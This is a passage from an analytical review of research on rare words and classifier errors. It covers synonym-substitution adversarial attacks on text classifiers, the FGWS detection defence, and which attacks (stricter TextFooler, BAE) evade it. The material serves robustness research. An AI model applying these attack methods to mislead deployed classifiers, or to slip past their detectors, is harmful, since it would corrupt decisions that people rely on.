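*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that people's topic labels matched the original for 77% of altered AG News items. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, replaced every word in 10,000 AG News items with a substitute chosen to fit its context, and trained a new LSTM on the result. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.4% for the original texts. Because the LSTM learned from the altered wording, this is little evidence about classifiers with standard training, but it does show that the altered texts kept most of the information about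 the topic.

Substitutions are more likely to change the correct answer when a task depends on exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy in judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell to 71.5% after TextFooler altered them. Replacing "mechanical" with "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer", for example, can change the answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a language model graded students' answers, synonym substitution harmed the grading more than typos did, partly because some substitutions had made the answers wrong or ungrammatical.

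### Whether wrong senses explain the effect of rare words

The high rates of mismatch so far all come from adversarial examples, where a program searched for damaging words. Lu and colleagues chose their substitutes at random, so such a search cannot explain why their versions with rarer words lowered confidence more than those with more common words. Wrong senses can explain that gap only if they occur more often among the rare substitutes or lower confidence more there.

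Rare substitutes can appear more harmful than frequent ones only because they more often have the wrong sense. Suppose a wrong-sense substitute lowers confidence in the true label by 10 points on average, and a right-sense one does not lower it at all. If 80% of rare substitutes and 50% of frequent ones have the wrong sense, the average drops are 8 and 5 points, even though rarity has no effect of its own. If 75% of each group has the wrong sense, both average drops are 7.5 points.

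Nobody seems to have measured these shares for Lu and colleagues' texts, and it is not obvious which would be higher. Rare substitutes like "bailiwick" can come from obscure senses, but common words tend to have more senses, so they have more chances to match the original word in the wrong sense. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a program that turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?" even though it filters out rare candidates and uses only the first sense in WordNet.

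When words were replaced with random common synonyms, some of the synonyms must have had the wrong sense too, yet the CNN's confidence hardly changed. This is some evidence against the view that changes in meaning, rather than in word frequency, affect the CNN's confidence.

Better substitutes would reduce the problem. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a language model chose synonyms with the whole passage in view. Researchers can also measure how often substitutes preserve meaning instead of assuming that they do. Tran (2026) had a language model judge each type of edit made by *perturber*, a software tool for altering test texts. The model judged the meaning unchanged in 74% of word-level edits and 100% of formatting changes, although the word-level group includes typos and dropped words as well as synonyms.

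The same method could compare rare and frequent substitutes on a large scale. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model compared 529 pairs of original and edited reviews to judge whether the opinion of each aspect, such as food or service, had changed. It agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, about as often as a single human rater did. But these edits were not selected for word frequency. If the model is less accurate on rare words, it might reject good rare synonyms more often than good common ones, so people would need to check a sample of both.

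## What happens when the meaning is kept

Replacing a word with a rare synonym that keeps the meaning should still cause errors if rarity is the problem, but few if the problem is a change in meaning. No experiment has kept meaning perfectly constant, but a few have come closer than those that used random or adversarial substitutions.

### A test set in which rare words matter

Schick and Schütze wanted a test on which a classifier that understood no rare words would score 0% and one that understood them all would score 100%. In *BERTRAM*, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2020, they tried to build such a test by rewriting the AG News, MNLI and DBPedia datasets. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. DBPedia consists of short encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, such as company and artist.

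They rewrote each dataset in five steps:

1. They fine-tuned BERT on part of the dataset. From the rest, they took texts with at least one word that had a rare substitute.
2. They kept only the texts that BERT labelled correctly.
3. In each text, they hid the replaceable words one at a time behind BERT's placeholder for a missing word. They picked the word whose absence most reduced confidence in the true class.
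4. If hiding that word did not change the label, they looked for another word to hide as well, up to a total of five. They discarded the text if the label still had not changed.
5. They replaced each hidden word with a rare substitute chosen at random.

One DBPedia text described a "japanese actor", which became a "nipponese histrion".

A substitute counted as rare if it appeared fewer than 100 times in a combined corpus of Wikipedia and books. BERT was pretrained on the same kinds of text, so these words were rare in its pretraining data as well as in the classification data. Each substitute was either a misspelling or a WordNet synonym with the same part of speech. The program replaced an average of 1.38 words per text in MNLI, 1.82 in AG News and 2.34 in DBPedia.

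Schick and Schütze used only synonyms for a word's most frequent sense. This excludes many of the obscure senses that caused the mismatches Chiang and Lee found, but the substitute will still be wrong when the writer meant a less common sense.

The program also never tried the rare substitutes on BERT while building the test. It searched for the words that mattered most to the label, then replaced them without searching for the synonyms that would hurt BERT's performance most.

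| Classifier and texts | MNLI | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, all texts | 50.5% | 56.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT-base, texts with at least one synonym | 53.4% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, all texts | 67.3% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, texts with at least one synonym | 68.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

By construction, the classifier scored 100% on these texts before the substitutions and 0% with the important words hidden. BERT's scores of around 50% therefore mean it got about half the labels right when it had to rely on the rare substitutes.

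These numbers do not estimate how common such errors are, because the test includes only texts whose labels depend on the replaced words. The program discarded texts that BERT could classify without them. The two models' scores are also only loosely comparable, because Schick and Schütze built a separate test for each model from its own predictions.

The test has no version that replaces the same words with common synonyms, so some of the loss could come from substitution of any kind. BERT's accuracy was lower on texts whose substitutes were rarer. This partial check is consistent with an effect of rarity, although the rarest synonyms in WordNet may also be the strangest.

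### Better vectors for the same words

The most informative comparison in *BERTRAM* uses the same rewritten sentences and changes only how BERT represents their rare words. A more accurate vector for a substitute should help the classifier recover the original label if the substitute keeps the right answer the same and BERT represents it poorly, but not if the substitute has changed the right answer.

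BERTRAM produces these vectors from a word's spelling and from sentences that contain it. Schick and Schütze trained it on frequent words, for which BERT already has good vectors. Training reduced the squared distance ‖e_w − v_w‖² between the known vector e_w of a word w and BERTRAM's estimate v_w. They then used BERTRAM to estimate vectors for rare words, taking example sentences from the Wikipedia and book corpus.

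They put the new vectors into BERT in two ways. They either replaced the vectors of a word's pieces with the single new vector, or kept the pieces and added the new vector after a slash, as a writer might put "useable / usable". To prepare BERT for this, they had doubled some words in the same way during fine-tuning and hidden others, so these classifiers were not trained in quite the standard way.

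| Vectors BERT received for the rare words | MNLI | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 50.5% | 56.5% | 49.3% |
| From an older method based on spelling | 37.2% | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| BERTRAM's, replacing the pieces | 53.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| BERTRAM's, added after a slash | 56.4% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
| Added after a slash, with the test texts as further examples | 59.8% | 62.5% | 74.2% |

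Because BERT had labelled all the original texts correctly, we can calculate how much of the lost accuracy the better vectors restored. On DBPedia, accuracy had fallen by 50.7 points, and adding the vectors after a slash restored 16.4 points, or 32% of the loss. The vectors restored 12% of the loss on MNLI and 15% on AG News. Poor representation could account for a larger share of the loss, because BERTRAM's vectors are only estimates.

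Some of this gain also occurs with more common words. Schick and Schütze made another version of MNLI that had no misspellings and allowed substitutes that occurred up to 1,000 times in the corpus. The new vectors improved BERT's accuracy in every frequency range tested. For RoBERTa, they helped only with words that occurred fewer than 500 times.

The last row of the table needs some caution because Schick and Schütze let BERTRAM use the unlabelled test texts as examples of how the rare words are used. If "histrion" had replaced "actor" in several of those texts, the surrounding words would have given many clues that it meant "actor". A classifier in ordinary use would not get such helpful examples. Still, the classifier was tested on the same sentences, and the better vectors restored about half of the accuracy lost on DBPedia.

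RoBERTa improved less, with gains of 2.8 points on MNLI, 0.9 on AG News and 6.4 on DBPedia when the vectors followed a slash, perhaps because its much larger pretraining corpus had already given it better representations of rare words. But on AG News texts with at least one synonym, its accuracy fell slightly, from 65.7% to 64.9%.

Some of the remaining loss may come from poorly chosen substitutes. Many readers would need a dictionary for "histrion", an archaic word for an actor. Other examples include "vineries" for "vineyards", "fantabulous" for "excellent", and the misspelling "ansers" for "answers". Measuring people's accuracy on the rewritten texts would help show how much of the loss comes from such choices. Better substitutes seem to help. Vladika and colleagues found that their context-based method preserved a text classifier's performance better than a competing method did.

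Schick and Schütze also tested rare words without substituting anything. They gave BERT phrases such as "A lingonberry is a ___" and measured how highly it ranked acceptable answers such as "fruit" or "berry". Their score averages one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1. For words with fewer than ten occurrences in Wikipedia, BERT-base scored 0.112 with its own vectors and 0.269 with BERTRAM's. A badly chosen synonym cannot explain the low score. The task is not classification, but the result is good evidence that BERT represented rare words poorly.

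*Dict-BERT* (2021) used dictionaries for the same purpose, supplying definitions of rare words during pretraining and adding two training tasks to help the model use them. Results improved on a standard set of language tasks and on eight specialised datasets. The added tasks may account for some of the improvement, but this result also suggests that better information about rare words can reduce errors.

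### Rare and common wordings of the same maths problem

A stricter way to control meaning is to ask people whether two wordings mean the same thing, as Hongyuan Lu and colleagues did in *Adam's Law*, posted in April 2026. They started with the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions with less common words and ten with more common ones. A program then chose the versions with the lowest and highest geometric-mean word frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared both versions with the original. Hongyuan Lu and colleagues kept a problem only if all three were sure the meaning was the same, which left 738 pairs.

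They also reworded questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to make 575 pairs.

| Model | Maths, rare wording | Maths, common wording | Multiple choice, rare wording | Multiple choice, common wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 67.47% | 69.74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 70.43% | 72.35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 75.30% | 77.04% |

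Common wording raised maths accuracy by about eight points for all three models, which date from 2024. Across seven sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, the gain ranged from four to nine points.

The language models in this experiment solve maths problems by writing out a series of steps, and a misunderstanding at any step can make the answer wrong. They are not classifiers in the narrow sense, because they do not choose from a fixed list of categories, and the experiment does not measure confidence in a true class.

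The multiple-choice questions are closer to classification, and the effect there is much smaller, at about two points, or a net difference of 10 to 13 questions per model. If 50 questions had changed between right and wrong at random, the net difference would typically be about seven, so the result for any one model could be partly luck. All three differences point in the same direction, but because the models answered the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

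Hongyuan Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could choose the right software tool for a request, another task of choosing from a list. Common wording raised accuracy from 60.53% to 66.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 61.40% to 64.04% for DeepSeek-V3. The test had only 114 pairs, so these gains amount to seven more correct choices for GPT-4o-mini and three more for DeepSeek-V3.

### Doubts about the maths scores

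The difference in maths scores between rare and common wording is too large to be chance, but the scores are surprisingly low. In *Adam's Law*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 59.5% on rare wording and 67.1% on common wording. The 72-billion-parameter version scored only slightly higher, at 61.0% and 68.6%. *Adam's Law* gives no maths score for the original wording, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.2% on unaltered GSM8K problems in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026).

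Bad rewording can explain at most 83 of the 210 problems that DeepSeek-V3 missed in common wording, because Llama-3.3-70B solved 655 of the same 738 problems in that wording. The prompt, the grading or a limit on answer length probably lowered the scores, and any of these could have lowered them more for rare wording.

The models also reportedly solved the common-wording version of every problem they had solved in rare wording, which is odd because rewording usually causes at least a few errors in both directions. The gain from common wording was nearly identical across the three main models, at 59, 59 and 61 problems. If these were mostly the same problems, a likely explanation is that the rare versions were confusing or wrong. Difficulty with rare words would be more plausible if the problems differed between models.

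The annotators should have removed the worst versions, but their standard may have been lenient. In an example from the translation part of the same dataset, "severe child abuse or trauma" became "intense child exploitation or mental harm", even though exploitation differs from abuse and trauma can be physical. In a maths problem, a shift this small can change the answer.

### Does common wording have to be easier?

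Hongyuan Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their result. It concerns a language model's loss on a text, which is the average of −ln Q over the words, where Q is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

Let P be a word's share of the training text and F(x) the geometric mean of P over the words in text x. The average of −ln P is exactly −ln F(x), so the loss can be written as:

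loss(x) = −ln F(x) + δ + η

Here δ is the average error in the model's estimates of word frequency, and η is the average effect of context on the loss. Suppose that the combined size of δ and η is at most E(x). A common wording x is then certain to have a lower loss than a rare wording x′ if:

ln(F(x) / F(x′)) > E(x) + E(x′)

This condition is hard to meet. Replacing "dull" with "soporific" in the invented sentence "this film is dull" lowers the geometric mean by a factor of 3.16, so the left side is only 1.15. Context can easily change the average loss by more than that, because words are usually much easier to predict in a sentence than from their frequency alone. So the theorem guarantees little about replacing a single word.

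It also concerns how predictable the question is, and a model can answer a predictable question badly. Hongyuan Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link between lower loss and better answers as a hypothesis, which their experiments support.

### Syntax and length

White and Arase vary word frequency within fixed grammatical patterns, but a language model that rewrites a whole problem may change much more than its vocabulary. In the maths pairs from *Adam's Law*, the common and rare versions were about the same length, averaging 25.9 and 25.3 words, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in results. But the common versions had simpler grammar. Their longest chain of grammatical dependencies between words averaged 5.02 levels, compared with 5.72 in the rare versions. A standard readability formula put the common versions at a school grade of 4.4 and the rare ones at 6.4,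 though part of that difference comes from the longer words in the rare versions.

Hongyuan Lu and colleagues note that these measures had almost no correlation with frequency across the maths texts, but the averages for the two versions still differed. Their better evidence comes from translation. Among 144 pairs with the same grammatical depth, common wording scored 20.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while rare wording scored 16.0. Grammatical depth therefore does not explain the translation result, but Lu and colleagues do not report the same check for maths.

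Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue in *Syntactic Blind Spots* that syntax is a cause of maths errors. They scored the grammatical complexity of GSM8K problems and found that all five models they tested failed more often on the complex ones. They then had a language model rewrite each failed problem to resemble the structure of a problem that the model being tested had solved. LLaMA-8B solved 103 of its failed problems in the new wording, which raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 83.3%. Qwen-7B solved 57, raising its accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9%.

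This evidence has its own weaknesses. Williamson and colleagues retried only the failed problems and added any successes to the original score, so accuracy could not fall. The model might have solved some of these problems on a second attempt without any rewriting. Their complexity score also includes the number of content words, so it partly measures length. The rewriting could have replaced rare words along with difficult grammar. The two papers show that rewording can help a model solve a problem, but neither separates the effect of vocabulary from that of syntax in maths problems.

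### Two names for the same drug

Drug names avoid much of this difficulty. A brand name and a generic name can refer to the same medicine, and swapping them leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in multiple-choice medical questions. A physician selected one brand for each generic drug, and two physicians removed questions that the swap made ambiguous or inconsistent. This left 378 questions from the MedQA test and 348 from the MedMCQA test.

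Brand names are much rarer than generic names in pretraining text. In Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens, the median generic name occurred 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Gallifant and colleagues found similar patterns in three other corpora, although they could not count words in the private training data of most of the models they tested.

When brand names replaced generic names, accuracy fell by about four points on average, and 21 of the 23 models did worse. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time, but their test answers still depended on which name appeared. One possible reason is that they had learned most of what they knew about each drug from text that used its generic name.

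This is probably the best-controlled evidence that a rarer name can do harm even when the meaning stays the same. Gallifant and colleagues did not report the reverse test because the original questions contained too few brand names, so the evidence does not show that switching to a more common name is harmless. Drug names are also a special case because they refer to specific things and often determine the answer.

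The models may also have memorised some of the questions with their original names. Two versions of Llama-3-8B with further medical training scored 80% and 85% on the original questions but lost 14 and 15 points when the names changed. The version without that training lost 7 points. This suggests familiarity with the original wording can make a model more sensitive to a new name.

Gallifant and colleagues found overlapping text in Dolma for 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of the MedMCQA ones, yet Llama-3-70B lost 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. This is evidence against the idea that brand names lowered scores mainly by disguising memorised questions, since MedQA scores should then have fallen more. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the greater overlap protected the MedQA scores, perhaps because a model can still recognise a memorised question after one or two names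 change. In that case, the larger drop on MedMCQA would be the better guide to how models handle brand names in unfamiliar questions.

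## What attacks and defences show about frequency as a cause

Swapping drug names tests one kind of word in a few hundred questions. Attacks on text classifiers supply far more cases, because a program can try thousands of substitutions and record which cause errors. Most of the substitutions that cause errors replace a word with a rarer one. To tell whether rarity causes the errors, one also has to know how often harmless substitutions do the same.

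### How often successful attacks lower frequency

Lu and colleagues ran six attack programs on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 test texts from IMDB and AG News. The programs took their synonyms from WordNet, HowNet or counter-fitted embeddings, and none used word frequency to choose them. The table shows how a text's n-gram frequency in the training set changed when an attack succeeded, averaged over attacks, models and datasets.

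| Length of n-gram | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% |
| 2 words | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% |
| 3 words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% |
| 4 words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% |

An error does not require a fall in frequency, since about 8% of the successful texts used words that were more common than those in the originals. Lu and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the examples that raise 2-gram frequency, but they treat falls as a strong tendency of attacks in general.

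These percentages describe only the attacks that worked. If nearly all synonym substitutions lower word frequency, then nearly all the successful ones will too, even if lower frequency does not cause the errors.

### How often any synonym is rarer

The size of this problem depends on the base rate, which is the share r of all altered texts, successful or not, that have a lower frequency than the original. If the remaining texts all have a higher frequency, the single-word figures imply that a frequency-lowering text is more likely to cause an error than a frequency-raising one by a factor of:

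(91.27 / 7.98) × (1 − r) / r

| Base rate r | How many times likelier an error is when frequency falls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 92% | 1.0 |

The same 91.27% could therefore mean that rarity matters a great deal or not at all. Lu and colleagues do not report the base rate for their attacks, but the averages in Mozes and colleagues allow a rough estimate for random synonym swaps. On IMDB, the replaced words had a mean natural-log frequency of 7.6 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The substitutes, including words that never occur in the training set, had a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. If both were normally distributed and independent, about 87% of random swaps would replace a word with a rarer one.

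Neither assumption is quite right. The base rate is probably higher for a whole text than for a single swap, because when a program replaces several words, the occasional small rise in frequency rarely outweighs all the falls. A base rate of around 90% is therefore plausible, and if it is that high, the count over six attacks provides very little evidence about cause.

Mozes and colleagues also tested whether the difference in frequency between replaced words and their substitutes could be due to chance. For every attack, the data favoured a real difference by a factor of more than 10^55. This is overwhelming evidence that the substitutes are rarer, but on IMDB, random substitution produced even stronger evidence of a difference than the attacks did. The test cannot show whether harmful substitutes are rarer than harmless ones, because it only compares substitutes with the words they replaced.

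### A larger fall that did less damage

The same paper reports the accuracies needed for that second comparison. Mozes and colleagues also tried PWWS and a genetic attack, which combines and refines many altered versions of a text, on IMDB reviews, where RoBERTa's normal accuracy was 93.4%. The table compares the accuracies under these attacks with those from their two tests on randomly selected words.

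| Substitution | Mean log frequency, replaced words | Mean log frequency, substitutes | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

Random synonyms were about 67 times rarer than the words they replaced, yet they changed only about one correct label in fifteen, so a large fall in frequency is not enough to cause an error in most reviews. PWWS's substitutes were only about 12 times rarer than the originals, but they changed more than half of the correct labels. Unlike random substitution, PWWS could replace any number of words, though in practice it replaced few.

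One reason is that PWWS targets the words that matter most to the classifier, while many random substitutions replace words that carry no opinion. In one favourable review, PWWS replaced "good" with "undecomposed", "wonderful" with "tremendous", "due" with "imputable" and "check" with "stop". RoBERTa labelled the original review "positive" with 99.2% confidence and the altered one "negative". Two of the new words are very obscure, but "stop" is more common in the training set than "check".

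This result does not rule out an effect of rarity. Rare synonyms may do harm only when they replace informative words, which random substitution mostly misses. A better test would be to replace the same words each time and check whether the damaging synonyms are rarer than the average synonym.

### The CNN and LSTM compared with RoBERTa

The first two rows of the table come close to that test, because both methods chose words at random and used the same WordNet synonyms. Mozes and colleagues ran both methods on all three models. The next table leaves out substitutes that never occurred in the training set.

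| Model, on IMDB | Log frequency, random synonyms | Log frequency, most damaging synonyms | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.4 | 3.9 | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| LSTM | 4.4 | 3.2 | 64.7% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 4.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% | 41.5% |

The most damaging synonyms were about 3.3 times rarer than random ones for the LSTM and about 1.6 times rarer for the CNN, with no difference for RoBERTa. The pattern on SST-2 was similar, with falls of 0.4 for the LSTM, 0.3 for the CNN and none for RoBERTa.

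This is better evidence about cause than the count over six attacks because it includes a base rate. It suggests that rarity in the training set makes a synonym more harmful to the two smaller models but not to RoBERTa, which may have learned the rare words during pretraining. Random synonyms also reduced RoBERTa's accuracy the least, by 6.1 points on IMDB compared with 13.0 for the CNN and 18.4 for the LSTM.

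The averages could still hide an effect in RoBERTa. For a word like "the" or "film", every synonym barely changes the model's confidence, so the program's choice is nearly arbitrary. Many words also have only one or two synonyms to choose from. If RoBERTa were sensitive to rarity only in the few words that decide the label, a mean over all the replaced words might not show it.

Words absent from the training set behave differently from rare ones. The averages with and without these words suggest that they made up nearly half of the random synonyms on SST-2 but only about a third of the most damaging ones for the CNN and LSTM. This estimate assumes that absent words count as zero in the averages, as they do in the paper's printed examples. One possible explanation is that an unknown word only removes evidence, while the model may have learned to associate a word seen two or three times with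 the wrong label. If so, the damage does not always increase as words get rarer.

### Why the equal-frequency test was inconclusive

In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues tested whether attacks need rare words by allowing only substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much less effective.

One would expect this result if rarity caused the errors, but the restriction also removed most of the candidate words. If a word has ten synonyms and only one is about as common as the word itself, the attack now has one substitute to try instead of ten. It would do worse even if frequency had no effect on the classifier. Mozes and colleagues point out this loss of candidates and leave open whether rarity caused the errors.

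A fair control would limit the attack to one synonym picked at random from the ten. If that attack succeeded more often than the one restricted to equal frequency, the number of candidates could not explain the difference. Researchers would still need to check the candidates' meanings, because a word's most common synonym may fit the sentence better or worse than the others.

### Replacing rare words to detect an attack

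Mozes and colleagues used the frequency difference to build a defence, which they call frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). It works on a finished classifier and requires no retraining:

1. Find every word in the text whose log frequency in the training set is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors (six neighbours for IMDB and eight for SST-2).
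3. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. Flag the original text as an attack if confidence in the label it first received has fallen by more than a second threshold, γ.

FGWS flags an incoming text X when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where X′ is the version with common words, y is the label predicted for X, and f(X)_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to y for X. Because y is the predicted label, FGWS does not need the true one.

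In the paper's main example, RoBERTa labelled the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the label to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both original words, and confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%. This drop of about 56 points would make the altered phrase easy to flag.

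Replacing the rare words in an altered text with FGWS can also correct the classifier's label. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on altered texts before and after this replacement.

| Substitution | IMDB, altered | IMDB, after FGWS | SST-2, altered | SST-2, after FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 87.3% | 91.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Most damaging synonym | 41.5% | 85.9% | 68.9% | 84.8% |
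| Genetic attack | 47.7% | 80.6% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 57.4% | 78.2% |

FGWS undid about two thirds of the accuracy loss from PWWS on IMDB. It also outperformed DISP, an earlier defence that uses two BERT-based networks to find and repair suspicious words. DISP restored accuracy to 68.7% on the same reviews.

Replacing rare words in ordinary texts did little harm on IMDB, where accuracy stayed the same for the CNN, rose by 1.0 point for the LSTM and fell by 0.2 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the CNN and RoBERTa and by 2.9 points for the LSTM. The drop was probably larger on SST-2 because its texts are shorter, so each bad replacement affects a larger part of the text.

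False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag no more than 10% of unaltered validation texts. On the IMDB test set, it then flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews and 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks. If ten in every thousand reviews were successful attacks, FGWS would catch about eight and raise about 92 false alarms.

Some false alarms come from the same poor synonyms that weaken the attacks. In a favourable IMDB review, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", producing "disagree recommend this dvd". The classifier's prediction changed from positive with 99.4% confidence to negative with 50.1%. In an SST-2 example, the skateboarder Tony Hawk became "kevin pitch".

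### Restoring the original word

FGWS can succeed by undoing an attack, so its success does not by itself show that common wording is easier for a classifier. An attack usually replaces a common word with a rarer synonym, and the most common synonym of that rarer word is often the one the attack removed. In the comedy example, FGWS recovered the original phrase, which RoBERTa had already classified correctly.

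In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) found that FGWS changed 68.9% of the words altered by attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews, and that 42.0% of those changes restored the exact original word. FGWS therefore restored about 29% of all the altered words and replaced another 40% with new words. The restored words may account for much of the recovered accuracy, particularly if they were the important ones.

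FGWS does not always have to restore the original word to be effective. When "galling" had replaced "bothersome" in "first good then bothersome", FGWS changed "galling" to "annoying", and RoBERTa labelled the fragment negative with 91.3% confidence, compared with 74.5% for the original. "Annoying" is a good synonym for both words, so this single case fits the idea that more common wording helps.

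It may also be that almost any further change would break an attack. The program chose its substitutes because they fooled the classifier in that exact combination, and a third word in the same position may not have that effect. One could separate this effect from that of frequency by replacing the same words with synonyms that are no more common. Mozes and colleagues ran a similar test on the CNN and LSTM, using a simpler method that replaced only words absent from the training set and picked related words at random. On IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, this method raised the CNN's accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4%, while FGWS raised it to 70.2%. But FGWS also replaced many more words, so the gap does not show how much choosing the most frequent candidate contributed.

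### Attacks that FGWS misses

If FGWS works by restoring original words, it should do best when it draws on the same synonyms as the attack. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation for FGWS's good results against PWWS, since both use WordNet. On equal numbers of altered and unaltered IMDB reviews, FGWS detected PWWS attacks on a CNN with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted embeddings. The gap was also large for an LSTM (80.1% and 71.8%), but for BERT the two scores were almost equal (89.2% and 88.0%).

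Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested FGWS on a wider range of attacks, including BAE and Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, which preserves meaning better. They also built their own detector, RDE, which ignores word frequency and checks whether a text's internal representation in the classifier is unusual. The table gives the share of attacks on BERT that each method caught while flagging 10% of unaltered texts.

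| Attack | FGWS, IMDB | RDE, IMDB | FGWS, AG News | RDE, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 88.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | 84.6% | 96.6% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| TextFooler, stricter | 72.6% | 98.8% | 63.8% | 98.2% |
| BAE | 62.1% | 93.8% | 64.3% | 96.6% |

The attacks in the last two rows are hard to detect by replacing rare words, but RDE caught nearly all of them. Yoo and colleagues attribute FGWS's lower scores to stronger constraints on those attacks and to its reliance on rare words. If they are right, many errors do not depend on a large fall in frequency, including errors caused by substitutes that preserve the meaning comparatively well.

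There is another explanation for BAE. Hauser and colleagues found that its replacements on AG News were extremely rare and very poor synonyms, so FGWS should have had plenty of rare words to replace. But if a substitute is unrelated to the original word, its synonyms will not lead back to the original. FGWS could then replace every rare word and still leave the text with the wrong meaning. The two papers may have used different attack settings, but together their results support the view that FGWS depends heavily on recovering the original wording.

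Enhos and colleagues found the reverse of what shared synonyms would predict. With FGWS in place, BERT's F1 score on attacked film reviews was 90.6 for TextFooler and 82.3 for PWWS, the lowest of the attacks tested. These scores measure how well the final sentiment label was predicted, whereas those in the other two papers measure whether FGWS detected an attack, which may explain part of the disagreement.

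FGWS also misses attacks whose new words are common enough to stay above its threshold. In one negative IMDB review, the genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient" in the phrase "the same old killings". "Ancient" occurs roughly 160 times in the training set, so FGWS didn't replace it, and RoBERTa still classified the review as positive. RoBERTa had been only 71.3% confident in the correct label before the attack, which probably made the label easy to change.

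### Training on rarer wording

If classifiers fail on rare wording because their training included too little of it, training them on more should reduce the errors. This is a more direct test of frequency as a cause. Lu and colleagues supplied the extra examples by adapting adversarial training, in which a program alters the training texts to make them harder and the classifier learns from the altered versions.

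Their method does not insert a single synonym. It represents each word by a blend of the vectors of the word and its synonyms:

blended vector = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K

Each s_j is the vector of one candidate, and the weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. The training program adjusts the weights in several small steps before the classifier learns from the blend. In the usual gradient-based version, each step shifts weight towards the candidates that most increase the classifier's error:

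change in w_j = α × (normalised gradient of the loss with respect to w_j)

The frequency-based version replaces the gradient with a count, so that weight moves towards candidates that make the text rarer:

change in w_j = −α × (normalised frequency of candidate j)

For single words, the frequency is the number of times the candidate occurs in the training data. For word pairs, it is the candidate's count with the word before it plus its count with the word after it. The program updates these counts during training, so it gradually stops treating a rare synonym as rare if the synonym has appeared often in training.

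In an invented example, "dull" has a count of 400, "boring" 300 and "vapid" 0, and each starts with a weight of one third. One step first normalises the counts by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares (500), which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. With α = 0.1, it then subtracts 0.08 from the weight of "dull", 0.06 from "boring" and nothing from "vapid". Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The step moves the blend towards "vapid" without using any information about the review's label or the classifier's errors.

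Lu and colleagues trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT with each method and attacked them with PWWS, TextFooler and a local search. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over all nine combinations of model and attack, and original accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Training | IMDB, original texts | IMDB, under attack | AG News, original texts | AG News, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
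| Standard | 90.1% | 10.7% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| Gradient-based | 86.7% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Frequency-based, single words | 89.2% | 67.8% | 92.7% | 84.4% |
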